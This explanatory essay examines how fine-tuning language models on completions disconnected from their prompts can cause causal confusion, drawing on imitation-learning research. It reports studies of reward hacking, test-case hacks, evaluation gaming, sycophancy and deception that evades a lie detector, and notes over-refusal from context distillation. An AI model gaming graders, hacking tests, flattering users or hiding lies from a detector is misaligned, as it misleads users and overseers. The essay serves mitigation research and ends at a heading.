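# Training on completions disconnected from their inputs and the risk of causal confusion

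## How a completion comes to be disconnected from its prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, or token, given the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. To make it an assistant, they train it further on examples of requests with good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The prompt is the request and anything else the model receives before it starts to write, and the completion is the reply it learns to produce. The chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in the RLHF Book calls SFT the simplest way to adapt a model to a task and the foundation for the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

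Write x for a prompt, y for its completion, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the whole completion after that prompt. SFT adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the N training pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Because the model generates one token at a time, log p(y | x) is the sum of the log probabilities of the completion's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A completion with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss falls most when the model raises the probability of completions to which it had assigned low probability.

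*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes a typical recipe. The model makes two passes over 27,540 annotated examples, and the loss is set to zero on every prompt token, so the model is trained to predict only the answers. The prompt therefore appears in the formula only as a condition, to the right of the bar. L has no term for who wrote y, what that writer had read, or whether a different x would have led to a different y. Meta's annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the answers in their data did depend on the prompts. But L can be computed just as well if the answers are shuffled among the prompts.

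A disconnected completion is a training completion that is unaffected by at least one feature of its prompt that would normally affect the answer. It can answer the question well and still not account for a requested length, a warning, or a bug in the tests supplied with the task. It may look like good data when read without its prompt.

### Three ways to break the link

A developer can edit the prompt after the model has written its answer, and developers have done this in safety training for years. Meta's team put a short text such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of requests designed to draw out harmful replies, let the model answer, and then fine-tuned it on those answers after removing the added text from the prompts. The model therefore wrote each completion under one prompt, the generation prompt, and was trained on it with another, the training prompt. The team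 made the two differ on purpose, so that the model would learn to behave as if the safety text were always there.

The technique is called context distillation, and it goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Its context, C, was fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Training minimized the divergence D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)), which compares the original model's predictions with C in view to the trained model's predictions without it. Training on C itself has a different effect. In the paper's example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list learns only that such lists occur and does not start its next text with 64. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) allowed more differences between the prompt that produces the completion and the prompt used in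 training. For instance, the model could reason on a scratch-pad first and then be trained to give the final answer directly. Recontextualization, described in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), allows any change of instruction, including a change to one that is more permissive of misbehavior.

Meta's team also found that context distillation could degrade the model on ordinary helpful requests and produce more false refusals. Even on hostile requests, the distilled answer could be vaguer than an original that was already good, because the model gave the safety text too much weight and fell back on generic concerns. *Llama 2* therefore limits the method to hostile requests and keeps a distilled answer only when a separate scoring model rates it above the original. Such a vague answer is disconnected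 from its prompt because its caution responds to a sentence that has been removed.

In the second route, researchers rewrite the answer and leave the prompt unchanged. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers then have the model criticize its reply and rewrite it without the harmful content. The new reply advises against the plan and mentions legal trouble, and the researchers pair it with the original question. They do this for 182,831 prompts, with four revisions each, choosing a principle at random from a written set of sixteen for each revision. The training pair does not include the principle that guided the revision.

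Not all of this data is damaged. The revised reply is still about wifi, and the request's harmfulness is the right reason to refuse it. The rewriting removes the usual link between asking for help and getting it, but the researchers preserved that link elsewhere in the mix by including two unrevised answers to each of 135,296 harmless prompts.

Finally, the answer may come from a source that saw a different input from the one used in training. *Aya Model* (2024) collected refusals from a teacher model that was given a safety preamble, then trained a multilingual assistant on them without the preamble. For some of Meta's data, the model writing the answers was also given a risk category, which human annotators had assigned to the request, and a template for handling the request. There is no sharp line between this and editing the prompt, and either method could produce the same pair of texts.

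The clearest measurements of how much the writer's extra knowledge matters come from mathematics, where the hidden information is the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct answers that it had written unaided, and separately on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in view. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.79 to 51.04 after training on the unaided answers and to 20.21 after training on the guided ones. The guided answers were written with a confidence that only makes sense if the writer already knows where the argument is going. In a related comparison, words of doubt such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from about 180 per answer to about 9. The guided answers were also roughly a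 sixth as long, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the hidden solution from the effect of the brevity it produced.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Completions sampled from the current model under the training prompt are on-policy. All others are off-policy, whether they come from a person, another model, or the same model under a different prompt. So context distillation as Meta practiced it is off-policy, even though the model wrote every word. The usual objection to off-policy training, described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, is that the student learns in contexts the teacher often reaches rather than those the student itself often reaches.

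Off-policy completions can still depend fully on their prompts, as when an annotator reads a prompt and answers it with care. An on-policy completion, sampled from the model under the training prompt, depends on that prompt as much as the model's behavior already does, so training on it should not teach the model to ignore prompts any more than before, unless the developer keeps only a biased selection of the samples.

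That protection fails if the text is on-policy but the target is not. In on-policy self-distillation, a student attempts a problem from the question alone, and a copy of the same model that also has the solution supplies the probabilities that the student should match at each token. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher either full solutions, plans or lists of subproblems. With each of these, the teacher solved at least 95.9% of the problems within eight tries, compared with 76.4% from the question alone. But the students scored 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, below a baseline of 66%. Some of them, shown only a question, wrote phrases like "the given solution", a habit learned from the teacher that made sense only in the teacher's context.

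### A worked example with two length instructions

Suppose we have a thousand simple factual questions. One sentence is enough to answer each of them, but an answer could also run to several paragraphs. Each question comes with the instruction "short" or "long", and the model initially follows such instructions.

Now pair instructions and answers at random. One coin toss picks the instruction and another picks the length of the answer, so the four combinations are equally common. Let q be the probability that the model gives to an answer of the requested length. The part of the loss that concerns length is then

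−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = ½, where it equals 0.69. A model that goes on obeying with 90% confidence pays 1.20. Training therefore drives the model toward ignoring the instruction and writing a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, whatever the prompt requests. (It does not learn to write answers of medium length, because the data contain none.)

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the general result behind this. If a teacher's predictions depend on a context R that the student cannot see, the student's best prediction is the average of the teacher's predictions over R, given what the student can see. The remaining loss is the information R gives about the teacher's output beyond what the student can already see (the conditional mutual information). In the shuffled data,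 R is the second coin toss. The visible instruction gives no information about that toss, so the student's best prediction is the same after "short" as after "long", and the remaining loss is log 2, the 0.69 above.

Next, throw the coins away. Give every prompt the instruction "long" and every answer a short text. Obedience is again a losing policy, but this time the data do not determine what should replace it. At least three rules predict every training answer, and they part company only on prompts that the training set lacks:

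| Rule | Simple question, "long" (the training data) | Simple question, "short" | Question that needs an essay, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore length requests and let the question decide | short | short | long |
| Invert length requests | short | long | long |
| Always be short | short | short | short |

All three rules reach the same loss, so adding more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Adding some "short" prompts with short answers would rule out inversion but not the other two. Which rule the model learns depends on its tendencies before training, because each update strengthens whichever existing tendency most readily makes a short text more likely. A model that already tends to answer simple questions briefly only has to learn to discount the instruction. One that nearly always follows the prompt might instead develop a tendency toward brevity strong enough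 to override any request. Inversion seems the least natural of the three for a model that has learned what "long" means, but that is a guess about the model, and the loss provides no evidence for it.

A milder variant trains on answers that a model wrote under the instruction "short" or "long", but with the instruction deleted from the prompts. The model will again learn to mix short and long answers, now in response to questions with no length instruction. But the data contain no examples of a length request being ignored, so they don't directly train the model to ignore one.

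In these datasets, an answer can be disconnected from a feature in three ways. The feature is absent if it shaped the answer but does not appear in the training prompt, as when a safety preamble is deleted. It is irrelevant if it appears in the prompt but the answers vary independently of it. It is contradicted if it appears in the prompt and the answer goes against it, as when an instruction to be honest is replaced with an instruction to lie but the honest answer is kept.

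Some absent features are more harmful than others, and the result of Hossain and colleagues helps explain why. If every answer was written under the same hidden preamble, R never varies, the mutual information is zero, and the student can in principle match the teacher exactly. Consistent with this, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports that context distillation did about as well as the prompt itself on many of its tests. A mathematical solution, by contrast, changes with every problem, and a student could match a teacher who has it only by working out what it contains. In one test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Hossain and colleagues cut off attempts that had ended in a wrong answer and let the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 77% of the time when shown the solution and 37% of the time without it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026),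 a review of the field, makes a similar distinction, in which teaching from hidden information is riskier the more that information presupposes the solution.

### Where the worry was put into words

In October 2025, Azarbal and colleagues published their method as a forum post and warned that a model trained on such pairs "could infer it does not follow instructions". In the comments, one reader suggested changing the task environment instead of the instruction, by collecting answers where no loophole exists, then adding a loophole and training on the original answers. The aim was to reduce reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the task was meant to require.

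A commenter replied that in the resulting pairs the model would "appear completely oblivious to hacking opportunities", and that this might generalize in surprising ways. The commenter also linked the idea to weaker instruction following, "because the model behavior ends up disconnected from the input". The commenter was asking a question and presented no experiment.

Like "long" in the example above, the loophole in that proposal appears in every prompt but is reflected in no answer, so again more than one rule fits the training data. The developer hopes the model will learn to notice the loophole and not exploit it. But a model that has stopped paying attention to its surroundings would give the same training answers, and it would also fail to mention a broken test.

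## Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers who train robots ran into a similar problem earlier. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task and a learner tries to reproduce the behavior. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, records what the expert observed and did, then trains a model, called a policy, to predict the action from the observation. SFT is behavioral cloning with the prompt as the observation and the completion as the action. In both, the data record what the expert did but not why, so a policy can predict the demonstrated actions for the wrong reason.

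de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two driving policies. Both learn from the same recordings with the same kind of network, but one sees the windshield and the dashboard, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts more than an instant, a lit lamp is an excellent sign that the driver will brake in the next frame too. The policy that can see the lamp learns to brake when it is lit, and drives badly. The other has to find a different cue and learns to brake for pedestrians.

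Causal confusion is an error about which features of a situation caused the demonstrated action. The brake light is a nuisance variable, a feature that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it.

### Why held-out demonstrations hide the fault

Write X for the observation at one moment, made up of features X₁ to Xₙ, and A for the expert's action. In the causal graph that de Haan and colleagues draw, some unknown subset of the features causes A. The previous observation and the previous action together influence every feature of X, including those that have no effect on A. For the car, this gives the path

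brake light ← previous moment → pedestrian in view → driver's action

The light and the action are correlated because both depend on what happened at the previous moment, but the light does not cause the action.

p(A | X) is how often the expert takes action A in recorded moments with observation X. p(A | do(X)) is how often the expert would take action A if somebody set X by hand, so that X no longer depended on its usual causes. Suppose a driver brakes in 10% of frames, in stretches of ten frames on average, and a light in each frame shows whether the driver braked in the frame before. Then p(brake | light on) is 0.9. If a mechanic wired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake for the same reasons as before, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.1.

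In these recordings, a policy that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver in 98% of frames. It does equally well on held-out recordings, because the driver's braking switches on the light there too. On the road, the light comes on only when the policy itself brakes, so a policy that starts with the light off never brakes.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in standard control tasks by showing the policy the expert's previous action. They used MountainCar (a car that must climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games, in which they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but could not see that action. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Without the previous action, rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations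 grew. With it, the policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower held-out loss and earned the lower reward.

They also reprint results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a history of the car's own positions:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
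|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone who chose between these policies by held-out perplexity would have picked the worse driver. The table shows this failure but not its cause, because it includes no test that changed the history while keeping the scene the same. The control tasks are better evidence because the researchers knew exactly which feature they had added.

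### Finding the right causes by intervention

With n features there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, one for each choice of which features count as causes. de Haan and colleagues train a single network to act under all of them. They represent a graph as a string G of n zeros and ones, multiply each feature by its entry in G, and give the network both the masked features and G. During training they draw a new G at random each time, so the network learns to imitate the expert from any subset of the features.

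The next step is to choose among the graphs by intervention. One method runs the policies in the environment and compares their total rewards. The other collects the expert's actions in the states where the policies disagree most. Both methods use a linear model to estimate how much each feature helps, so the search does not have to try all 2ⁿ graphs.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes and identified the true causes. On Pong and UpNDown, running the policies did as well as a policy that had never seen the previous action. Querying the expert did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs features that separate causes from nuisance variables. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation lowered the reward after intervention from −137 to −145 when running the policies and from −140 to −165 when querying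 the expert.

The correct graph could not be determined from the demonstrations, and more recordings of the same driver would not have helped. The missing information came from rewards or from new answers by the expert.

### Copycats, and the case for a different diagnosis

The most common nuisance variable is the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a policy's reliance on it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, a car that waits at a red light and drives off on green changes its action only once in the recording, so a policy that repeats the previous action gets every frame right except the one where the car should start moving. They say this happens when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer the previous action from recent observations.

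To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. For all six simulated robots they tested, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of the expert's on Hopper and less than 3% of it on Humanoid. More predictable clones also tended to earn less reward. The researchers' proposed remedy trains the policy to discard information about its last action, except what that action shares with the correct next one. This needs no further access to the expert, but the developer has to know beforehand which nuisance variable to remove.

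*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes all of this to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a policy meets in training and in use, and disputes that the problem is causal. A policy's actions affect what it sees next, so a small mistake leads to unfamiliar states and then to more mistakes. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε. DAgger, a method in which the expert corrects the policy in the states it actually reaches, can hold this to about Tε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1.

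They object to the causal account because the supposed confounder, the previous observation and action, is observed. With every variable observed, they argue, cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data and demonstrations that cover all situations. On this view, the brake-light policy fails because its data are finite or its network can't represent what the expert does, and the remaining errors are concentrated around the moments when the driver changes action. In their own runs on common benchmarks, with 25 demonstrations each, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against 4,487. These tasks did not have the previous action added to the input. Their only comment on the weak cloning results of de Haan and colleagues is that stronger optimization and different models gave reasonable performance.

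The two diagnoses of the brake light problem lead to much the same practical advice, which is to distrust held-out error and check the policy on its own behavior. They differ over the effect of unlimited data, though Spencer and colleagues concede that if the expert acts on a cause the learner cannot observe, poor performance would persist however much data one collected.

Including an input can also cause a fault that no amount of data fixes. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a human takes over when a robot controlled by a large model goes wrong, and a small network learns the correction, which is the human's action minus the robot's intended one. If the intended action is one of the small network's inputs, the network can copy it with the sign reversed. Adding the correction back then cancels the large model's output, and the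 small network has to learn the whole task alone. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any dataset, learning the correction with this input has exactly the same solutions as cloning the human from scratch. They removed the intended action from the input. With their full method and two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

### Robots that ignore what they are told

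The policy in the brake-light case relies on a misleading input, but some recent robot policies have the opposite fault of ignoring their instructions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate human demonstrations.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions for a simulated task reduced success less than most other changes to the task. When they deleted the instruction, the success of a model called OpenVLA-OFT barely changed on one group of tasks. They then replaced the target, asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep reaching for the original object.

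Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how often this happens. They tested three models on the standard tasks with and without instructions, then gave new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes:

| Model | Standard tasks, with instruction | Standard tasks, no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
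| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The exception among the standard tasks is a group in which the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on this group fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, so the model does use language where nothing else in the input predicts the action. Removing the old target object from the scene also raised average success on one set of new instructions from 20% to 40%, so some ability to follow instructions had survived, but the sight of a familiar object overrode it.

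The training data explain much of this. *APT* (2026) and *LangGap* (2026) both point to how little the language varies. *APT* attributes this to each demonstration containing many images and movements but only one instruction. *LangGap* cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot datasets were linguistically unique. If each scene comes with only one task, the scene already identifies the task and the instruction adds no information.

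Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, put this in a formula. Take two datasets that share neither camera viewpoints nor tasks. The normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task, which is 1 when either one determines the other, is then

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety (entropy) of viewpoints and tasks inside the two datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is zero and the viewpoint gives away the task completely. They fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with data of this kind, then gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint. It carried out the first instruction. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success on such mismatched tests from 0.2 to 0.75. Variety alone was not enough: in a simulated test with another model, going from two viewpoints to ten brought success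 down to zero, because each task had its own viewpoint.

Some policies do respond to language, however. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), adding two irrelevant words to the instruction changed the success rates of six models by at most 4.5 points but lowered SmolVLA's by 36.3 points. Language therefore affects SmolVLA's behavior, though not in the way its developers intended.

### A real cause that has no effect

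With disconnected completions, the feature the model learns to ignore is also a real cause. A request for a long answer normally makes answers longer, but in the shuffled length data it makes no difference. This is closer to the robots ignoring instructions than to the brake light example, but it differs from the robots' case in two ways.

The robots' instructions were redundant. The human operator did what the instruction described, so a policy that followed the instruction and a policy that relied on the scene would both fit the demonstrations. The scene's only advantage in training was that it was easier to learn from. When a feature is irrelevant to the output or contradicted by it, relying on that feature raises the loss, so training pushes the model harder to stop relying on it. On the other hand, the part of a robot model that produces movements often starts from random values, with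 no learned tendency to follow instructions, while an assistant model has usually had a lot of practice following them before it sees any disconnected data.

If researchers write an answer first and then change the instruction above it, the new instruction did not cause the answer. A model that learns to disregard the new instruction has learned the correct relationship between the two, and in that sense it is not confused. The mistake would come later, if the model also treated a user's instruction as irrelevant to the answer.

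### An expert who knows more than the learner

The generation prompt is a cause of the completion that the model cannot see in training. In imitation learning, an expert acting on private information is a closer parallel to this than the brake light example. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides causes hidden from the imitator into those the expert can see and those the expert cannot. The generation prompt is the first kind, since whoever wrote the completion had read it.

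*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games, but not told where the prize was, correctly learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model itself plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in its data the choice of a box always revealed where the prize was. The right probability is still one half. The paper calls this a self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

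The correct procedure treats the model's own choices as interventions, written do(a), which carry no information about the hidden cause. In an experiment with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often, each model played three runs of twenty rounds. The model that took its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of its runs it settled on a poor machine. The model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

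The same reasoning applies to text, where each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Let c be the hidden generation prompt, x the training prompt, and y₁ to yₖ the words so far. A model that has learned to predict the expert's text implicitly holds the belief

p(c | x, y₁…yₖ) ∝ p(c | x) · p(y₁ | c, x) · … · p(yₖ | c, x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)

This update is right when the expert wrote those words, because an expert who had read c would choose words that fit it. When the model wrote them without seeing c, they are no evidence about c, and the belief should stay at p(c | x).

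Suppose a model learned from a teacher who had the solution to each mathematics problem and stated the answer in the first line. Given a problem with four answers that look equally plausible to it, the model will state one and argue for it as confidently as if it had seen the solution, and it will be wrong three times in four. This would account for the loss of words expressing doubt and the drop in accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured after training on guided solutions, although they did not test this explanation.

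*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) studied when a learner can recover from not knowing something the expert knows. In the paper's version of the slot-machine game, the learner sees noisy feedback after each pull. Depending on small changes in the noise, a learner trained by behavioral cloning sometimes picked a machine at random and stayed with it through 2,000 rounds of contrary feedback. A learner trained on its own play matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

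A similar division appeared in two simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed. Giving the cloned policies the last five steps of history made them worse, but policies trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline.

This only partly supports on-policy training. The guarantee holds when later observations reveal the hidden context and early mistakes can be undone. If the feedback in the game is pure noise, no method works. A model that answers a mathematics problem in a single reply gets no feedback, which may explain why on-policy self-distillation from a teacher with the solution still lowered scores in Du and colleagues' experiments. An agent that runs code and reads the error messages is in a better position, because it can learn from its environment what the writer of its training data knew.

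### Predictions for language models

Together with the analysis of the loss in the length example, this work on imitation yields several predictions that experiments can check:

1. If a feature is visible in the prompts and the answers vary independently of it, or go against it, the trained model will respond to that feature less. Deleting the feature from the prompts will have a much weaker effect of this kind.
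2. If the hidden context varies from prompt to prompt, the model will write as though it had that context, and will commit early to a guess about it. The harm will grow with how much the context reveals about the answer beyond what the visible prompt does.
3. Loss on held-out pairs of the same kind will look healthy throughout. The damage will appear when a tester changes the feature and keeps the rest of the prompt as it was.
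4. Completions sampled from the model under the training prompt will do less damage than completions from elsewhere, unless a teacher or a selection rule with hidden information brings the problem back.
5. More pairs of the same kind will not repair the fault. Pairs in which the feature does change the answer will, as the third object did for the robot arm.

The forum comment from October 2025 goes further than any of these by raising the concern that obliviousness to a loophole might generalize. The formulas above neither imply this nor rule it out, since they cover only the training distribution. Generalization is the most speculative part of the concern because its extent depends on how the model represents the feature and on what it had learned before.

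### Whether scale removes the problem

Larger models with broader training might avoid these errors. Unlike a driving policy, which is trained only on driving, a language model is trained on text about experiments, confounders and brake lights. A shortcut that works in one part of this data fails in another, so learning the real structure helps the model predict all of it. The model can also infer hidden causes that leave traces in the text, such as which website a passage came from, based on its style. The argument by Spencer and colleagues supports this expectation when every cause is visible and the data cover every situation.

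When a cause c is hidden from the model, the model can do no better than the average that Hossain and colleagues derived, which weights each value of c by how often it occurred in the training data. More data from the same sources makes that average more precise, but does not show which value of c applies in a particular case. For example, a model may be able to infer that a solution was written with an answer key, but not what the key contained. Ortega and colleagues conclude that neither a more expressive model nor a larger dataset removes the bias, though they add that it hardly matters when the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

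General ability seems to help in robotics. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 99.6% on LIBERO-Plus with prompting alone. Most of the benchmark's disturbances concern cameras, lighting and layout, so the score does not directly measure whether the model follows a changed instruction. The result does show that the tasks are no longer hard for a model that has not cloned the benchmark's demonstrations.

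When completions are disconnected from their inputs, scale could either increase or reduce causal confusion. Each additional fine-tuning pair is further evidence that the instruction has no effect, and a more capable model may learn this pattern from fewer pairs. But broader pretraining also gives a model a better understanding of what instructions are for, which may help it recognize that the pattern applies only to the training prompts.

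## Answers written under a different prompt

Recontextualization offers an early test of these predictions because the developer decides how the training prompt differs from the generation prompt. When the two prompts contain opposite instructions, many of the resulting training pairs have a completion that doesn't follow its prompt. Azarbal and colleagues checked how this affected instruction following in most of their experiments. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and Neev Parikh later studied the same kind of mismatch using requests for long and short answers, where disobedience is easy to measure.

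### Recontextualization step by step

Azarbal and colleagues designed the method for cases where the reward is flawed and the developer has some idea how. Suppose a scoring model sometimes gives high marks to dishonest emails. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The developer adds "be honest to the user" to each request, or leaves the request alone, and samples answers from the model.
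2. The scoring model grades the answers as usual.
3. The developer swaps the added sentence for "lie to the user" and updates the model as though it had written the answers in reply to that.
4. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

Recontextualization only requires the training prompt to be more permissive than the generation prompt. If the generation prompt asked for honesty, a training prompt with no added sentence is already more permissive, so it doesn't have to ask for lies. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) lists recontextualization beside inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts.

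The argument for the method is that training never rewards the model for lying after a request for honesty. The prompt in each training pair invites the model to lie, so an honest answer shows the model staying honest despite the invitation, and a lie shows it lying only because someone asked it to.

The second half assumes that the model connects the lie to the request. A model that ignored such requests would learn from the same pair to lie whether or not it was asked to. So the method relies on the model using its instructions, but many of the pairs it produces encourage the model to ignore them.

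### Three tests without reinforcement learning

In the evaluation-gaming test, each user request came with a crude grading criterion, such as length or the presence of keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote fifty answers to each request, a judge model picked the one that best met the criterion, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the selected answers. Another judge scored how much the trained model gamed the grading, from 0 to 10.

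Gaming increased whenever the generation prompt and the training prompt were the same, even when both told the model not to exploit the grading. When the generation prompt discouraged exploits and the training prompt encouraged them, the gaming score fell by 0.34 points from its level before training, and the quality of the answers stayed at about 9.2 out of 10. Encouraging exploits only during generation raised the gaming score by 1.3 to 1.85 points.

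When the answers were generated under a neutral prompt, training on them reduced gaming only if the training prompt encouraged gaming. Irrelevant instructions didn't help, and an instruction not to overfit to the criteria increased gaming. A general invitation to overfit worked better than a description of the particular cheat, which suggests that developers don't need to foresee every trick.

The test-case experiment used simple Python problems, each with three tests, the first of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes all three is a hack written to fit the error. The team again sampled several answers from GPT-4.1-mini and trained on those that passed the most tests. When prompted without added instructions after standard training, the model produced hacks on up to about 33% of problems. Generating the answers under "no hack" instructions and training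 on them under "hack" instructions lowered this to about 11%, with more than 53% of programs correct.

Recontextualization improved behavior in this setting even when the team took one answer per problem, with no selection or reward. The change therefore came entirely from pairing answers with a different prompt, as one would expect from context distillation.

To study sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, the team used Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not yet trained as an assistant. They gave it a little ordinary SFT, then ran three rounds in which it wrote answers and was trained on the best of them, as scored by a reward for both quality and sycophancy. Half of the requests gave the model an opportunity to flatter the user. On those requests, recontextualization matched the quality of standard training with less sycophancy, and it did not reduce quality on the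 ordinary ones.

### The lie detector and a later correction

The fourth setting used reinforcement learning on emails that an assistant writes. The team had a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the activity inside the model, and it caught 70% of lies. To build the training signal, they gave a truthful email 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1. A lie chosen at random therefore earned

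0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

points on average, which is less than the truth earned. Lying pays only for a model that learns which lies get past the detector.

The team fitted a scoring model to these preferences and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against it for about 300 steps. Standard training raised the share of deceptive emails by as much as 48.6 percentage points. When the generation prompt included "be honest" and the training prompt had no added instruction, the share ended 1.7 points below where it started. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also kept deception low, but the model improved less at the task.

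With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the same calculation gives −0.85 for a random lie, and standard training alone reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%. Recontextualization from a neutral prompt to "lie" reduced it only to 6.0%, and honest emails also earned less reward than under standard training (1.71 against 1.90). A reader of the post concluded that the method has a downside when the developer isn't sure that the reward would have taught anything bad.

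Azarbal and colleagues later corrected their account of why the method had worked with the weak detector. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage, A, which is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. For every token, the algorithm also computes a ratio:

r = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote the answer)

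The token's contribution to the objective is

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) gives two reasons for clipping: it discourages large moves away from the old model, and it keeps a few extreme ratios from making the updates noisy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) spells out the consequence for each sign of A. A rewarded token gives no incentive to raise its ratio past 1 + ε, and a penalized token gives none to lower it below 1 − ε. Where the clipped value applies, as *iGRPO* (2026) derives, the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

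Normally r starts at 1, and clipping does nothing until the model has changed. But Azarbal and colleagues computed the numerator with the training prompt and the denominator with the generation prompt, so r could be far from 1 before learning began. For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and a deceptive phrase has probability 0.2 after the generation prompt "be honest" and 0.5 after the training prompt "lie". Its ratio is 2.5, so the phrase gets no reinforcement if the email scores well. An honest phrase with those probabilities reversed has a ratio of 0.4, so it gets no penalty if its email scores badly. In this example, clipping alone blocks both updates that would have taught the model to lie.

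That calculation shows how the rule could favor honesty, but the team's own checks suggest that a cruder effect was enough to produce the result. Many completions dropped out of the update, which restrained training in general. The results were comparable when the researchers imposed similarly skewed ratios on standard training, or used random instructions in place of "lie". They now recommend using the training prompt in both halves of the ratio. They also maintain that the prompt's meaning still affects how well the method works, and warn that the same restraint could hold back learning on harder tasks.

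The correction weakens the lie-detector result as evidence that the contrast between prompts prevents deception. It does not affect the other three settings, because fine-tuning on selected answers involves no such ratio. Even so, Azarbal later commented that irrelevant prompts had given similar results in a couple of recontextualization settings. They had failed in the evaluation-gaming test.

### What the answer retains of a deleted prompt

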